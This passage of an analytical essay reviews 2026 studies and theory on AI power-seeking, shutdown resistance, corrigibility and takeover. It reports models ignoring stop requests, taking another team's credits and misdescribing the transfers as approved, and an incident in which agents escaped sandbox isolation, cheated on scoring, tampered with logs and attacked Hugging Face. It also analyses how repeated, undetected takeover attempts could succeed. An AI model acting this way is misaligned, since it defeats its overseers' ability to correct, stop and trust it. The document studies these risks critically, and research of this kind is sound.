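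Several studies in 2026 tried to avoid these problems by giving models ordinary work. In *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026), seven models looked after a Linux server, doing 400 tasks each, or 2,800 in all. The researchers counted a model as power-seeking if it took more access or resources than the task required, evaded oversight or resisted termination. An AI judge flagged 51 tasks, and human reviewers confirmed 40 of them, or 1.4 per cent of the total. After this review, the rates ranged from 0 for Grok 4 Fast to 5.6 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. To check that the judge could recognise power-seeking, the researchers also told a model to seek power, and the judge flagged it in every run.

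Even the highest rate may be misleading, because Gemini had access to the names of the coming tasks and sometimes started on them without waiting for instructions. That looks more like confusion than an attempt to gain power. Threatening models with termination if they passed too few tests didn't increase power-seeking. The rate was 1 per cent with the threat alone and 2 per cent without it. But Claude Opus 4.6 did react to the threat when its pass rate fell just short of the required 70 per cent. It went back to repair earlier tasks and openly gave the shortfall as its reason.

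The same models did much worse when a security alert ordered them to abandon their work. Azarm and colleagues counted this separately from power-seeking, but it bears on the correction step. GPT-5.2 refused in about 40 per cent of runs, and Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70 per cent of the alerts. The alerts carried the right code, but Opus argued that an attacker could have copied it. Its suspicion was wrong in this case, though a system that obeyed every message labelled an emergency would be easy to sabotage.

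Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) dealt with this excuse in *ShutdownMod* by letting models check a digital signature. They took records of real and simulated programming work, inserted a request to stop, and had seven current models respond. Using 50 jobs from each of three collections, six wordings of the request and ten places to insert it, they ran 63,000 tests. Models failed to comply in 0.8 to 3.6 per cent of cases, depending on the collection. The researchers also tested requests that nobody could verify, and fake ones hidden in a file the model had to read. The right response to a fake request was to keep working. The results for Terminal-Bench 2, a set of tasks that models do by typing commands, were as follows.

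| Model | Ignored a verifiable request | Ignored an unverifiable request | Stopped for a fake one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

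Fable 5 always stopped when the shutdown order carried the signature, and it was hard to fool with fake orders. It appeared to resist shutdown nearly a quarter of the time when the signature was missing, but most of this was probably caution about who was giving the order. Gemini has the opposite weakness, because it obeys most fake requests as well as genuine ones.

In the tests based on real conversations between programmers and AI, about 61 per cent of the failures came after the model had checked the signature and found it genuine, so doubt about the source doesn't explain all of them. Many models said that the task came first or that they had nearly finished. When Kimi K3 was told to stop because the budget was running out, it replied that it had to "quickly apply the fix". In all three collections, models ignored requests to stop least often when the reason given was that the team had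 cancelled the task. We would expect this if models keep going to finish the job, because a cancelled job no longer needs finishing. Cancelling the task wouldn't give a model that valued its own survival any less reason to resist. But the models' explanations are only their own accounts, and in the most common programming benchmark they gave none for about half the failures.

The rates are low, but they matter if people rely on stop requests often. At a rate of 0.3 per cent, GPT-5.6-Sol would ignore about 30 stop requests a day from a company that sent it 10,000. The tests measured only whether the model would stop when asked, and the company could still switch off the machine some other way.

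*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that models seek power because it is useful. The study gave ten models seven workplace tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one task, a team's cloud service was about to run short of credits. The model could follow the procedure by cutting costs or asking for an extension, or it could take another team's credits without approval. Other shortcuts involved using an account with more access or tampering with the controls that would end a job. Each model attempted eight versions of each task, three times each. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 attempts, or 5.1 per cent.

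The versions differed in ways that test the explanation, and each of them had 210 attempts.

- When the rules forbade the shortcut and the official route worked, models took the shortcut 4 times.
- When the task was critically important, they still took it only 4 times.
- When the official route was blocked, they took it 37 times.
- When the rules allowed the shortcut and it was useful, they took it 17 times.
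- When the rules allowed it but it was useless, they took it once.

The last two figures are what we would expect from instrumental convergence, since the only thing that changed was whether the shortcut helped. The blocked route also resembles the case of the theorem-proving system, which had more reason to attempt a takeover when it was unlikely to succeed by ordinary means. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reviewed the records of all 86 cases and confirmed that in 83 the model had taken a shortcut to get its task done. In 74 of those 83, it had tried the official route first.

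The behaviour fell far short of a plan to gain power. In one blocked task, GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team and said that the finance department would sort it out later. GPT-5.5, in the same task, reported the shortfall and left the work unfinished. Some models described an unauthorised transfer as approved, which would make the problem harder to notice, but the researchers found no coherent strategy against the people the models worked for. A follow-up with two Gemini models suggests that simple measures help. When the official route was blocked, the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 attempts. Reminding them of the policy reduced this to 4, as did giving them a proper way to report that they were stuck.

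### Whether more capable models do it more

Bostrom expected more intelligent agents to be better at recognising what would help them achieve their goals. If so, considerations about goals should have more influence on the behaviour of more capable models. Järviniemi and colleagues tested a similar prediction on 23 models in 11 office situations, collecting more than 600,000 responses. In one situation, the model chose which messages a chief executive should see, and one of the messages recommended discontinuing the model.

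The researchers varied 12 features of these situations independently. Six were "strategic", such as whether the company might replace the model, whether its goals conflicted with people's, and whether disobedience would achieve anything. The other six included the date, the amount of irrelevant text and instructions to act independently. The two groups explained about the same amount of the models' unsanctioned behaviour, and this balance was similar for the least and most capable models. More capable models were more sensitive to one strategic feature, conflict between their goals and people's, though individual models varied a lot. The researchers were less confident about these comparisons between models than about their results for single models.

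*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026), by contrast, concludes that reasoning ability amplifies tendencies towards self-preservation and power-seeking. It compares 13 leading models, along with three versions that don't reason at length before answering. Both studies could be right, because this one is about how much models misbehave, and a model might misbehave more often without strategic considerations explaining a larger share of its misbehaviour. The study also found large differences between models, which makes any general rule about capability doubtful.

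In the workplace tests, power-seeking doesn't rise steadily with capability. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took a shortcut in *Instrumental Choices*. Opus completed more of the server tasks than any other model, with a power-seeking rate of about 1 per cent. In *ShutdownMod*, Qwen 3.8 27B, a fairly small model that anyone can download, resisted the most. This is evidence against the simple claim that smarter models seek more power. But companies also put more safety training into their best models, and those models may be better at recognising a test. Models clearly mentioned that they might be in a test in only 11 of the 1,680 *Instrumental Choices* transcripts, though a model might suspect this without writing it down.

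Capability could also increase the risk indirectly, by letting models work on harder problems for longer. On the server, power-seeking occurred in 8.7 per cent of tasks that took 16 to 20 turns, compared with 1 per cent of those that took five or fewer. Some of this may reflect Gemini's confusion. Grok 4 Fast avoided power-seeking partly because it gave up early, and it completed at most 43 per cent of its tasks. A customer would probably prefer a model that kept trying, but Azarm and colleagues found that persistence was one reason models cheated on the tests.

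In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) judged the quality of 19 earlier studies of systems available up to mid-2025. They rated the evidence for self-preservation, strategic deception and several other properties as "weakly plausible", which describes the strength of the evidence, not the size of the risk. None of the studies was a good predictor of behaviour outside the laboratory, and Uuk and colleagues think researchers may not be able to test the most dangerous behaviour realistically without acting irresponsibly. The incidents of 2026 involved real targets, but nobody had designed them to answer a research question.

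### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, but about 1,200 of them ended up sharing an unauthorised message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours the agents had a way to cheat on every exercise. They then worked together for days to get the scoring program to accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, by noze, reports more than 70,000 messages on the board and says that 700 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

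OpenAI said the agents broke in to steal solutions to the exercises, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR's investigators later concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the scoring program worked. On both accounts, the agents wanted access to another company's computers as a means to a better score, so this is a real case of power-seeking in the sense used by the standard argument. Hadshar had found no such cases in 2023. Tampering with logs also matters for the correction step, since people can't correct behaviour they can't see.

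The attack is less like the final steps of the argument, because the agents had a limited goal. They sought access that would help them get a good score in a hacking exercise, which is very different from seeking permanent power over humanity. But the attack weakens a reassuring suggestion by Hägele and colleagues that failures of advanced AI might resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal, since hundreds of agents pursued a wrong goal together for several days.

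Not all of the agents took part in the attack. The LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* quotes one that decided another agent was probably uploading harmful files, called this "malicious" and declined to join in. So at least one agent could recognise the attack as wrong, which makes it harder to attribute the whole incident to misunderstanding.

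Critics such as Boudry, who think that language models have no real drives, can still explain all this without attributing volition to the models. On their account, training rewards high scores, so it produces systems that do whatever tends to raise them, and a group of such systems did so on a large scale. That may well be right, and if it is, we have reason to expect similar trouble wherever a score is at stake and less reason to expect it elsewhere. But this explanation doesn't contradict Omohundro or Bostrom, who also used words like "want" to describe behaviour, and Hugging Face suffered the same intrusion whichever description is correct.

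The evidence about motives has limits. Greenblatt and two METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a beSpacific post that reproduces the opening of their report. They wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. A LessWrong commenter criticised the company for imposing very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent inquiry. noze reports that 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed, so the agents' records of their work are not fully reliable.

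Other companies have had similar trouble. Anadolu Agency's July 2026 article *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* reports that Anthropic blamed the breaches on misconfigured tests. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. It wants the companies to log such cases and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, including the "motives" behind the behaviour and how training produced them. Nobody can currently say whether such incidents are becoming more common because models seek power more readily or because companies run far more agents on harder tasks.

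The table compares the main pieces of evidence.

| Evidence | What the models sought | As a means to what | Against clear instructions? | How far it went | Does it grow with capability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths test with shutdown, 2025 | To stay on | Finishing the problems | Rarely, once the instructions were clear | Up to 95% of attempts, within one task | Resistance was high in the three most capable models |
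| Blackmail scenario, 2025 | To avoid replacement | Unclear, perhaps survival | Often | Up to 96% of attempts, in a fictional company | Not established |
| Server administration, 2026 | Extra access and resources | Mostly finishing tasks, sometimes confusion | Sometimes | 0 to 5.6% of tasks, depending on the model | No clear pattern, but more common in longer tasks |
| Workplace shortcuts, 2026 | Credits, accounts and running time | Finishing the task | Usually | 5.1% of attempts | No, two leading models never did it |
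| Stop requests during programming, 2026 | To keep working | Finishing the task, or guarding against a fake request | Yes, sometimes after checking the signature | 0.8 to 3.6% on average | No, a fairly small model resisted most |
| UK office situations, 2026 | Various, including influence over their own future | Mixed | In some versions | Rare until researchers adjusted the tests | Only sensitivity to conflicting goals grew |
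| Attack on Hugging Face, July 2026 | Access to another company's computers | A better score | Against the isolation that OpenAI intended | About 700 agents, over several days | One incident can't show this |

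## Whether a capable machine would let itself be switched off

Most of the AI models that Biyani and colleagues tested nearly always stopped when they received an order they could verify. But the standard argument is about machines that could disable the off switch or talk people out of using it, and its fifth step is that they would. Researchers have mostly studied this step with simple theoretical models of a person, a machine and a switch.

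Russell's coffee robot resists being switched off because it is sure that fetching the coffee is the right thing to do. If it thought its owner might have a good reason to stop it, such as a fire in the kitchen, it would have a reason to leave the switch alone. This is the idea behind the off-switch game.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game between a person and a robot. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it isn't sure what that is. The robot moves first. It can switch itself off, act at once without giving the person a chance to intervene, or announce its plan and wait for the person to let it go ahead or switch it off.

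Suppose the robot estimates that an action has a 0.6 chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 0.4 chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20, or −2, on average. Switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits, and the person knows whether the action is good, she will allow a good action and stop a bad one. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0, or 6, on average, so the robot defers to her.

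Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the other two options. It is strictly better whenever the robot has any doubt about whether the action is good or bad, even if it is 99 per cent sure that the action is good. Waiting helps only because the robot learns from the person's decision whether the action is good. If a coin toss decided whether the robot went ahead, waiting would be worth −1, and the robot would do better to switch itself off.

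Now suppose the robot is certain that the action is worth +10, and the person wrongly stops it one time in ten. Waiting is worth 9 and acting at once is worth 10, so the robot no longer defers, even though it is no more intelligent than before. The 2025 paper *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* reaches the same result in a more general version, where a machine without uncertainty never does best by deferring to a person who makes mistakes. If the person made no mistakes, both options would be worth 10, and even a certain robot would have no reason to bypass her.

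If the robot is right, the person gains when it refuses to wait. But a robot that was certain and wrong would also refuse, and she would lose 20.

The game also assumes that the robot's only aim is to benefit the person, which means much of the problem of giving it good goals is already solved. A robot whose only goal was to calculate pi wouldn't wait for anyone's approval, however unsure it was about what people wanted.

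### How the reason to defer can disappear

An uncertain robot can do best by deferring to a person even if she is fairly unreliable. In the first example, if she is wrong one time in ten, waiting is worth 4.6 instead of 6, and it remains the best option until she is wrong about 43 per cent of the time. But if the robot learns enough to be more than about 95 per cent sure that the action is good, it does better to act without asking someone who is wrong one time in ten. If she is wrong only one time in a hundred, that threshold rises to about 99.5 per cent.

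Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accepted that a machine shouldn't always defer to people. For example, it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car to show a big red off switch to a toddler it was taking to preschool. They also pointed out that the robot in their game can learn what is good only from the person's decision. If it had other sources of information, it might disable the switch, consult them, and then decide for itself.

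Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) had already argued in *Corrigibility* that uncertainty wasn't enough to make a machine accept being switched off. They imagined a machine that tries to maximise everyone's inner satisfaction but doesn't know what produces it. It would study whether opiates or stimulants worked better, and would resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people. The machine is uncertain and learns from people, but its designers told it to learn the wrong thing, and its doubts about drugs don't lead it to doubt that instruction.

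*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) shows that a machine can stop deferring to a person if there is even a small chance that her answers will mislead it. In one example, Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. It thinks the hotel's value to her is equally likely to be any number from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. Asking is worth 40.5, because Alice will refuse in the one case in ten where she would dislike the hotel. But Rob might mishear her, or she might not admit what she wants. If her answer is misleading more than about 1.2 per cent of the time, Rob does better to book without asking.

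The threshold is low because Alice would lose only 10 from the worst mistake. Suppose instead that a plan has a 0.99 chance of being worth 10 and a 0.01 chance of being worth −500. Acting at once is worth 4.9 on average, and asking is better even if the person gives the wrong answer a third of the time. So a machine that recognises a small chance of disaster has a strong reason to ask.

A machine that doesn't recognise the danger is more worrying. Neth borrows an example from Russell in which a machine could stop climate change with a plan that would turn the sky permanently orange. If it is confident enough that people would accept this, it may go ahead without asking. Whether it asks depends on its initial beliefs about what we want, and Neth suspects that giving a machine the right beliefs is as hard as giving it the right objective, which is the difficulty the off-switch game was meant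 to avoid.

Neth also objects that a machine might not value learning. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent can't expect to do worse by getting free information before it chooses. But his theorem applies only to agents that maximise expected utility and are certain that they will revise their beliefs correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may avoid information because it could be misleading. Revising beliefs perfectly can also take an impractical amount of computation, so a sensible machine would allow for its own errors. Neth shows that such a machine should sometimes refuse free information.

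These objections refute the guarantee, but Neth accepts that a machine like Rob might still defer most of the time. He also notes that nothing in the design of current language models obviously corresponds to a rule such as maximising expected utility. The game therefore gives one reason why a machine might accept correction, but we can't use it to predict how often actual systems will.

### Why willingness to be corrected is hard to specify

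Another approach is to build a machine that accepts correction whether or not it agrees. Soares and colleagues call a system "corrigible" if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. A corrigible system must let them alter it or switch it off, and must not deceive or manipulate them. It should repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. Any new systems it builds must be correctable too.

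"Corrigibility" tries to specify only how a machine should handle being shut down. Suppose a machine expects to score 100 by working, and gets a separate score for shutting down when someone presses a button. If shutting down scores 20, the machine has a reason to keep people away from the button, and if it scores 200, the machine has a reason to make them press it, perhaps by doing something alarming. The obvious solution is to give the machine exactly the score it would have expected if nobody had pressed the button, and to adjust that score as its prospects change. Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the paper, came up with this method, called utility indifference.

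Soares and colleagues found two problems with it. First, the machine has no reason to keep its shutdown system working. If the machine writes software to control heavy equipment on a building site, it won't accept even the slightest inconvenience to make sure the equipment also stops when someone presses the shutdown button.

The second problem is that the machine could gain by arranging its own shutdown. Suppose it will get a reward of 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so it expects 5. It could build a small arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, when the machine gets 10. The reward for shutting down has to match that, so it would also be 10. The machine therefore expects 10 instead of 5, without changing the coin's odds. In more serious cases, it might take wild gambles and arrange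 for someone to switch it off whenever they failed.

Penalties for deceiving people don't solve the problem either, because they give the machine a reason to look for deceptions that the programmers' definition doesn't cover. Shutdown is also hard to define for a machine halfway through constructing a building, since stopping all the equipment at once could endanger people nearby.

Soares and colleagues concluded that the problem was "wide open". Soares and Yudkowsky later made the stronger claim that accepting correction is "anti-natural" for a powerful intelligence. The earlier group's failed attempts all concern machines that maximise a utility function, and the group suggested that a solution might have to abandon that framework. Others have kept the framework but changed the goal. *Shutdown seeking AI* (2024) proposes a machine whose goal is to be shut down, so that if it ever worked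 out how to escape human control, it would shut down instead of harming anyone. Soares and colleagues had warned that such a machine might manipulate people into shutting it down, but *Shutdown seeking AI* treats this danger as less serious.

### Thornley's theorems

In *The shutdown problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved three theorems that cover a wider class of machines, including some that don't maximise expected utility. The first is that a machine that prefers its shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to prevent people from pressing it, and one that prefers it pressed will try to get it pressed. This holds under six conditions, including that the machine doesn't mind tampering with the button and cares only about the results.

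The second theorem implies that useful machines will usually have such a preference. Suppose a machine can discover from 0 to 5 facts in either a short run or a long one. For runs of the same length, it prefers more facts to fewer. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the machine's preferences are complete and transitive, it can lack a preference in at most 6 of these pairs. For example, if it is indifferent between 3 facts in a short run and 4 in a long one, it must prefer 4 in a short run to 4 in a long one. It therefore prefers one run to the other in at least 30 of the pairs, which gives it a reason to influence when it shuts down.

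The third theorem concerns patience. A useful fact-finder should be willing to give up 50 facts today to find 101 tomorrow. Suppose people will switch it off tonight unless it spends today preventing them, and it is indifferent between being off and running without finding any facts. It will give up today's 50 facts to stay on and find 101 tomorrow. A more patient machine would give up more. Thornley concludes that the qualities that make a machine useful also make it harder to shut down.

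Thorstad objects that these theorems leave out what happens when somebody asks the machine to stop. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. A machine's preferences could likewise depend on whether people have asked it to shut down. An urgent request is also evidence that carrying on could be disastrous. Thorstad agrees that machines won't always do what we want, but he thinks this is far from showing that they would ignore an emphatic warning of catastrophe.

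Thornley had considered training machines to dislike tampering with the button. He worried that a machine might learn to avoid only the methods that came up in training, and later think of another, such as making a decoy button. He also worried that its dislike might be too weak to stop it from taking an unusually good opportunity. Thornley and Thorstad disagree mainly about how well training works, which the theorems can't settle. Thorstad's dog is a fair example of learned obedience, but people have thousands of years of experience with how dogs behave unsupervised, and much less with capable machines.

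Thornley proposes giving machines incomplete preferences. A machine could prefer more facts to fewer within runs of the same length, but have no preference between runs of different lengths. Thorstad reports that Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents this way in 2026. The agents moved around a small grid collecting coins, and could press a button to make the game longer. They learned to collect nearly as many coins as possible in the time they had, and to choose the length of the game almost at random.

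Thorstad objects that this wastes opportunities. An agent like this picks the shorter game about half the time, however many extra coins the longer one would bring. Some loss is unavoidable, since the aim is to build a machine that won't go out of its way to keep running. But a company might not accept the loss if a rival's less cautious machine collected all the coins.

### What greater capability changes

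Intelligence alone doesn't make a machine resist correction in any of these models. In the off-switch game, a highly intelligent robot will wait for a person's decision if it is unsure what is best and trusts her judgement, while a less intelligent one will go ahead if it is certain and thinks she might be wrong. Losing the ability to correct machines would therefore result from how people design and train them, and it is a mistake to treat that loss as part of being intelligent.

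Capability still matters because a machine needs it to resist being switched off. Thornley points out that MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, has no information that people can shut it down and no way to stop them, so its goals don't affect whether they can.

Greater capability can also weaken a machine's reason to defer to people. As it learns more about what they want, it has less to gain by asking them, and as its judgement improves, more of their decisions will seem as unreliable to it as a toddler's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making a machine willing to wait reduced its performance more when it had more actions to choose from. They therefore expected human oversight to become harder to maintain as machines' decisions became more complex.

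In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani, Russell and colleagues found that a machine that knows things a person doesn't will sometimes avoid shutdown, even when it shares the person's goals and the person is perfectly rational. Suppose a machine that manages a hospital's electricity detects a fault and wants to cut the power to one ward for a second. The engineer on duty can't see the fault, so she would be right to refuse on the information she has. The machine may therefore serve her goals better by acting without asking. Garber and colleagues also found that allowing limited communication between person and machine can make the machine defer less.

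All of this makes deference based on uncertainty harder to keep as machines improve, but people also defer for other reasons. A doctor will usually accept a patient's refusal of treatment even when she is sure he is making a mistake, because it is his decision. Learning more medicine gives her no reason to override him. A machine with the same attitude could stay correctable however much it knew, but Soares and colleagues couldn't find a utility function that would produce that attitude. Current models that obey requests to stop may have learned something like it, or only that obeying scores well. We could tell the difference only if a model was sure that people were wrong to stop it and could prevent them.

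## Whether greater intelligence is enough to take control

A machine that is sure people are wrong to stop it may try to prevent them and fail. The sixth step of the standard argument is that it would succeed, which some defenders treat as almost automatic. The philosopher Leonard Dung argues in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* that if AI is capable of disempowering humanity by 2100 and tries to, it will.

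How much this statement tells us depends on what "capable" means. A good burglar is capable of robbing a museum but may still get caught. If "capable" means that the machine would win whatever anyone did, the statement is true by definition, and the question is whether people could build such a machine. Dung argues that they could, because AI is advancing quickly and current systems can already do a lot. But this evidence is only about the machine, and whether it would win also depends on who opposes it and what resources they have.

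### Humans and chimpanzees

Defenders often support this step by comparing humans with chimpanzees. Chimpanzees are strong, but humans decide how much forest chimpanzees keep, and the usual explanation is that humans are more intelligent. A machine as far ahead of us as we are of chimpanzees could then decide what happens to us. Another version of the argument is that human and chimpanzee brains differ only slightly, yet humans achieve vastly more. If small differences matter that much, a machine slightly more intelligent than people might achieve far more than we do.

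Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, thinks the usual explanation is mostly wrong. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob isn't cleverer than Alice, but he lives among people who have shared and saved up discoveries over many generations, and who coordinate through banks and the internet. Grace argues that a machine with the intelligence of one human, and nothing else, would be about as powerful as Alice. She adds that human brains may differ from chimpanzee brains partly in what helps us communicate. In that case, we have little reason to expect a similar jump just above the human level.

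Grace is right that culture and numbers explain much of human power, but she recognises that this may not protect us from AI. A language model starts with much of what Bob's ancestors wrote down, and her best guess is that AI systems will be better than people at absorbing knowledge and at coordinating. Some knowledge is not on the internet, such as the design work built into a factory, which even the factory's owner may not be able to explain. But an AI system that people let run the factory could benefit from that work just as the owner does.

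If people's power comes from being able to use what their society knows, a machine's power would depend largely on what people let it do. A person can use that knowledge because others employ them, pay them and listen to them, and people could refuse to treat machines that way. Chimpanzees never had this kind of control over humans, such as deciding whether humans could own land.

### Who starts with the resources

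Grace also doubts that a somewhat cleverer machine would quickly have better technology than everyone else. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, a mathematician famous for his brilliance. A machine a little cleverer than von Neumann probably couldn't build a better weapon by itself.

She makes an exception for work that depends on the few best people in a field. The first machine to solve a problem that no mathematician can solve has overtaken all of humanity at once. OpenAI's claim about the Navier–Stokes problem would be an example, if correct. But a mathematician can finish a proof without a laboratory or anybody's permission, and very few steps towards taking over the world can be completed that way.

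Among humans, intelligence brings surprisingly little power. Grace cites a rough estimate that people with an IQ of 130 earn $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, and notes that Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world. She also answers a possible objection, that humans are too similar in intelligence for such comparisons to show much. The human range looks wide in chess, she argues, because computers took from the 1950s until 1997 to go from amateur to world-champion level.

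These comparisons count against the idea that intelligence automatically leads to power. But they are weaker evidence about machines, because clever people can't copy themselves and mostly live under laws that protect others from them.

Money, allies, legal rights and a trustworthy reputation also help people gain power. Grace knows of no reason to think that a more intelligent person must eventually gain control over someone who has more of everything else. AI systems mostly lack these other advantages, since they own nothing and their earnings go to the companies that run them. Their human rivals can also use AI. For a large, slow decision, a person with a good AI tool may do nearly as well as an independent AI agent, and an employer who can't tell what the agent wants may prefer the person.

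Grace's last objection is that the standard argument would also predict that large corporations take over the world. They can do things that no individual can, their goals differ from ours, and they seek power, yet people more or less keep them under control. A defender can reply that corporations consist of people, who may refuse an order or talk to a journalist. Grace accepts that such differences might matter, but says the argument then has to include them. Defenders can do this fairly easily, because a company staffed by copies of one model would lose much of the protection that such employees provide, though perhaps not all of it, since at least one agent refused to join the attack on Hugging Face.

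### Problems that more thinking doesn't solve

Another objection is that intelligence has diminishing returns. In the 2023 essay *Can a Paperclip Maximizer Overthrow the CCP?* (the Chinese Communist Party), Hanania argues that some problems are too easy for extra intelligence to help. Once you understand that 5 × 5 is 25, being cleverer won't help you understand it better. Other problems are too hard, and he says no amount of intelligence would make Xi Jinping resign and dream of playing American football for the Kansas City Chiefs. Hanania thinks most problems are of one kind or the other, and that we forget this because we care so much about the few things that only some people can do. He calls himself a complete novice on AI and says his confidence is low.

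To plan a takeover, a machine would need a good model of how people and governments behave. Chess programs can improve by playing against themselves because a simulated game of chess is the same as a real one, but a simulated country is very different from a real one. Countries are also hard to model because the number of possible relationships grows faster than the number of people, from 3 pairs among three people to 15 among six. The machine would have to test its model against the world, and Hanania argues that this would require the control it was trying to get. That goes too far, since a machine can learn a good deal about people just by talking to them. Still, as Pinker similarly argues, any intelligent system has to learn through observation and experiment, which limits how much a machine gains by thinking faster.

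Suppose a project would take people 12 months of thinking and 6 months of experiments. A machine that thinks 100 times faster could do the thinking in less than four days. If the experiments still take 6 months, it finishes the project only about three times as fast as people would. A commenter on Hanania's essay complained that Covid vaccines took roughly a weekend to develop and another eight months to test, though the tests found almost nothing to fix. A machine could skip such tests, but it would risk its design not working.

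Hanania considers a machine that improvises its way to power. It might first manipulate a few engineers, then take over its company, and then a state. He argues that it would face stronger opponents at each stage, while people would have more time to react and build other AI systems to oppose it. If its chances of success at five successive stages were 90, 80, 60, 40 and 20 per cent, its chance of getting through all five would be about 3.5 per cent. He concludes that a clever machine would foresee this and settle for making its company more efficient.

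But a machine could try again if nobody noticed that it had failed. With 20 independent attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once would rise to about 50 per cent. Detecting failed attempts is therefore very important, and the agents that tampered with logs in July were interfering with one way of doing so.

Hanania's argument is also weaker for tasks that involve competing against an opponent. A slightly better fork is of little use, but even a small improvement can be valuable in a contest because the result depends on who is better. Grace therefore includes competitive tasks among those where machines could have plenty of room to improve beyond human level, though she adds that their opponents may improve too.

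A commenter on Hanania's essay raised a more serious objection, that a machine could use brute force, such as engineering a highly contagious and deadly disease, without needing to understand the Senate. In an article in Persuasion, a critic of such fears answers that the same AI could help people design vaccines. It could, but people would have to make the vaccine and deliver it to billions of others, while a disease spreads by itself. Hanania's objection is therefore stronger against a machine trying to govern people than against one willing to kill them. But a machine that runs on chips people make and electricity people supply would soon stop working if it killed those people before it could replace them.

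A machine might get round all these limits if it could repeatedly make itself more intelligent. The Persuasion essay replies that nearly all real processes eventually stop improving. That may be true, but a machine could still reach the level needed for a takeover before its improvement stops. Grace makes the better objection, that feedback loops can run at very different speeds. Technology already helps people improve technology, and this has not produced a superintelligence in minutes. To predict a sudden takeover, defenders of the risk argument need evidence that machine self-improvement would be fast.

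### Capability and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base their account of AI on the difference between what a system can do, which they call capability, and how much influence it has, which they call power. They set out this account in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, Kalish contrasts it with the standard argument. People who worry about superintelligence assume that more capable models will be more powerful, so they concentrate on keeping control of powerful models. Narayanan and Kapoor want to use institutions, incentives and regulation to prevent capability from turning into power.

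Narayanan and Kapoor think greater intelligence will usually turn into power slowly. As a Jotwell review explains, they distinguish invention from innovation and diffusion. Creating a new language model is invention, using it to build a better legal research tool is innovation, and getting law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they describe a long causal chain between increases in capability and effects on society. A model may pass the bar exam years before any firm lets it file a document without a lawyer checking it.

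One reason for the delay is that a system can be right on average and still be unreliable. In February 2026 Harvard's Berkman Klein Center announced a paper by Kapoor, Narayanan and others that proposed measuring the reliability of AI agents separately from their accuracy. An employer can tolerate some unreliability by checking the work, but a machine attempting a secret takeover couldn't ask anyone to do that, and one bad mistake might expose it.

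Narayanan and Kapoor also think that control involves much more than aligning a machine's goals or having a person approve its actions. *AI as Normal Technology*, Velikov's summary of their essay, lists auditing, monitoring, circuit breakers and "least privilege", which means giving a system only the access it needs for its task. A bookkeeping program, for example, could be allowed to read invoices but not to transfer money. These measures don't require the machine to have good values, but people have to set them up properly.

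Critics reply that the delays may not last. *AI is not normal technology*, a LessWrong post, accepts that benchmarks can be misleading and that organisations adopt tools slowly, but argues that AI may still change human life more than any earlier technology. Kalish expects profit and the race between the United States and China to speed up adoption. Both points concern systems that people choose to adopt, but a system that breaks into other computers doesn't have to wait to be adopted. OpenAI's agents, for example, got into Hugging Face despite a sandbox meant to contain them. Slow adoption limits only the power that people choose to give AI, so stopping a system from taking more depends on computer security.

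### Many fast copies

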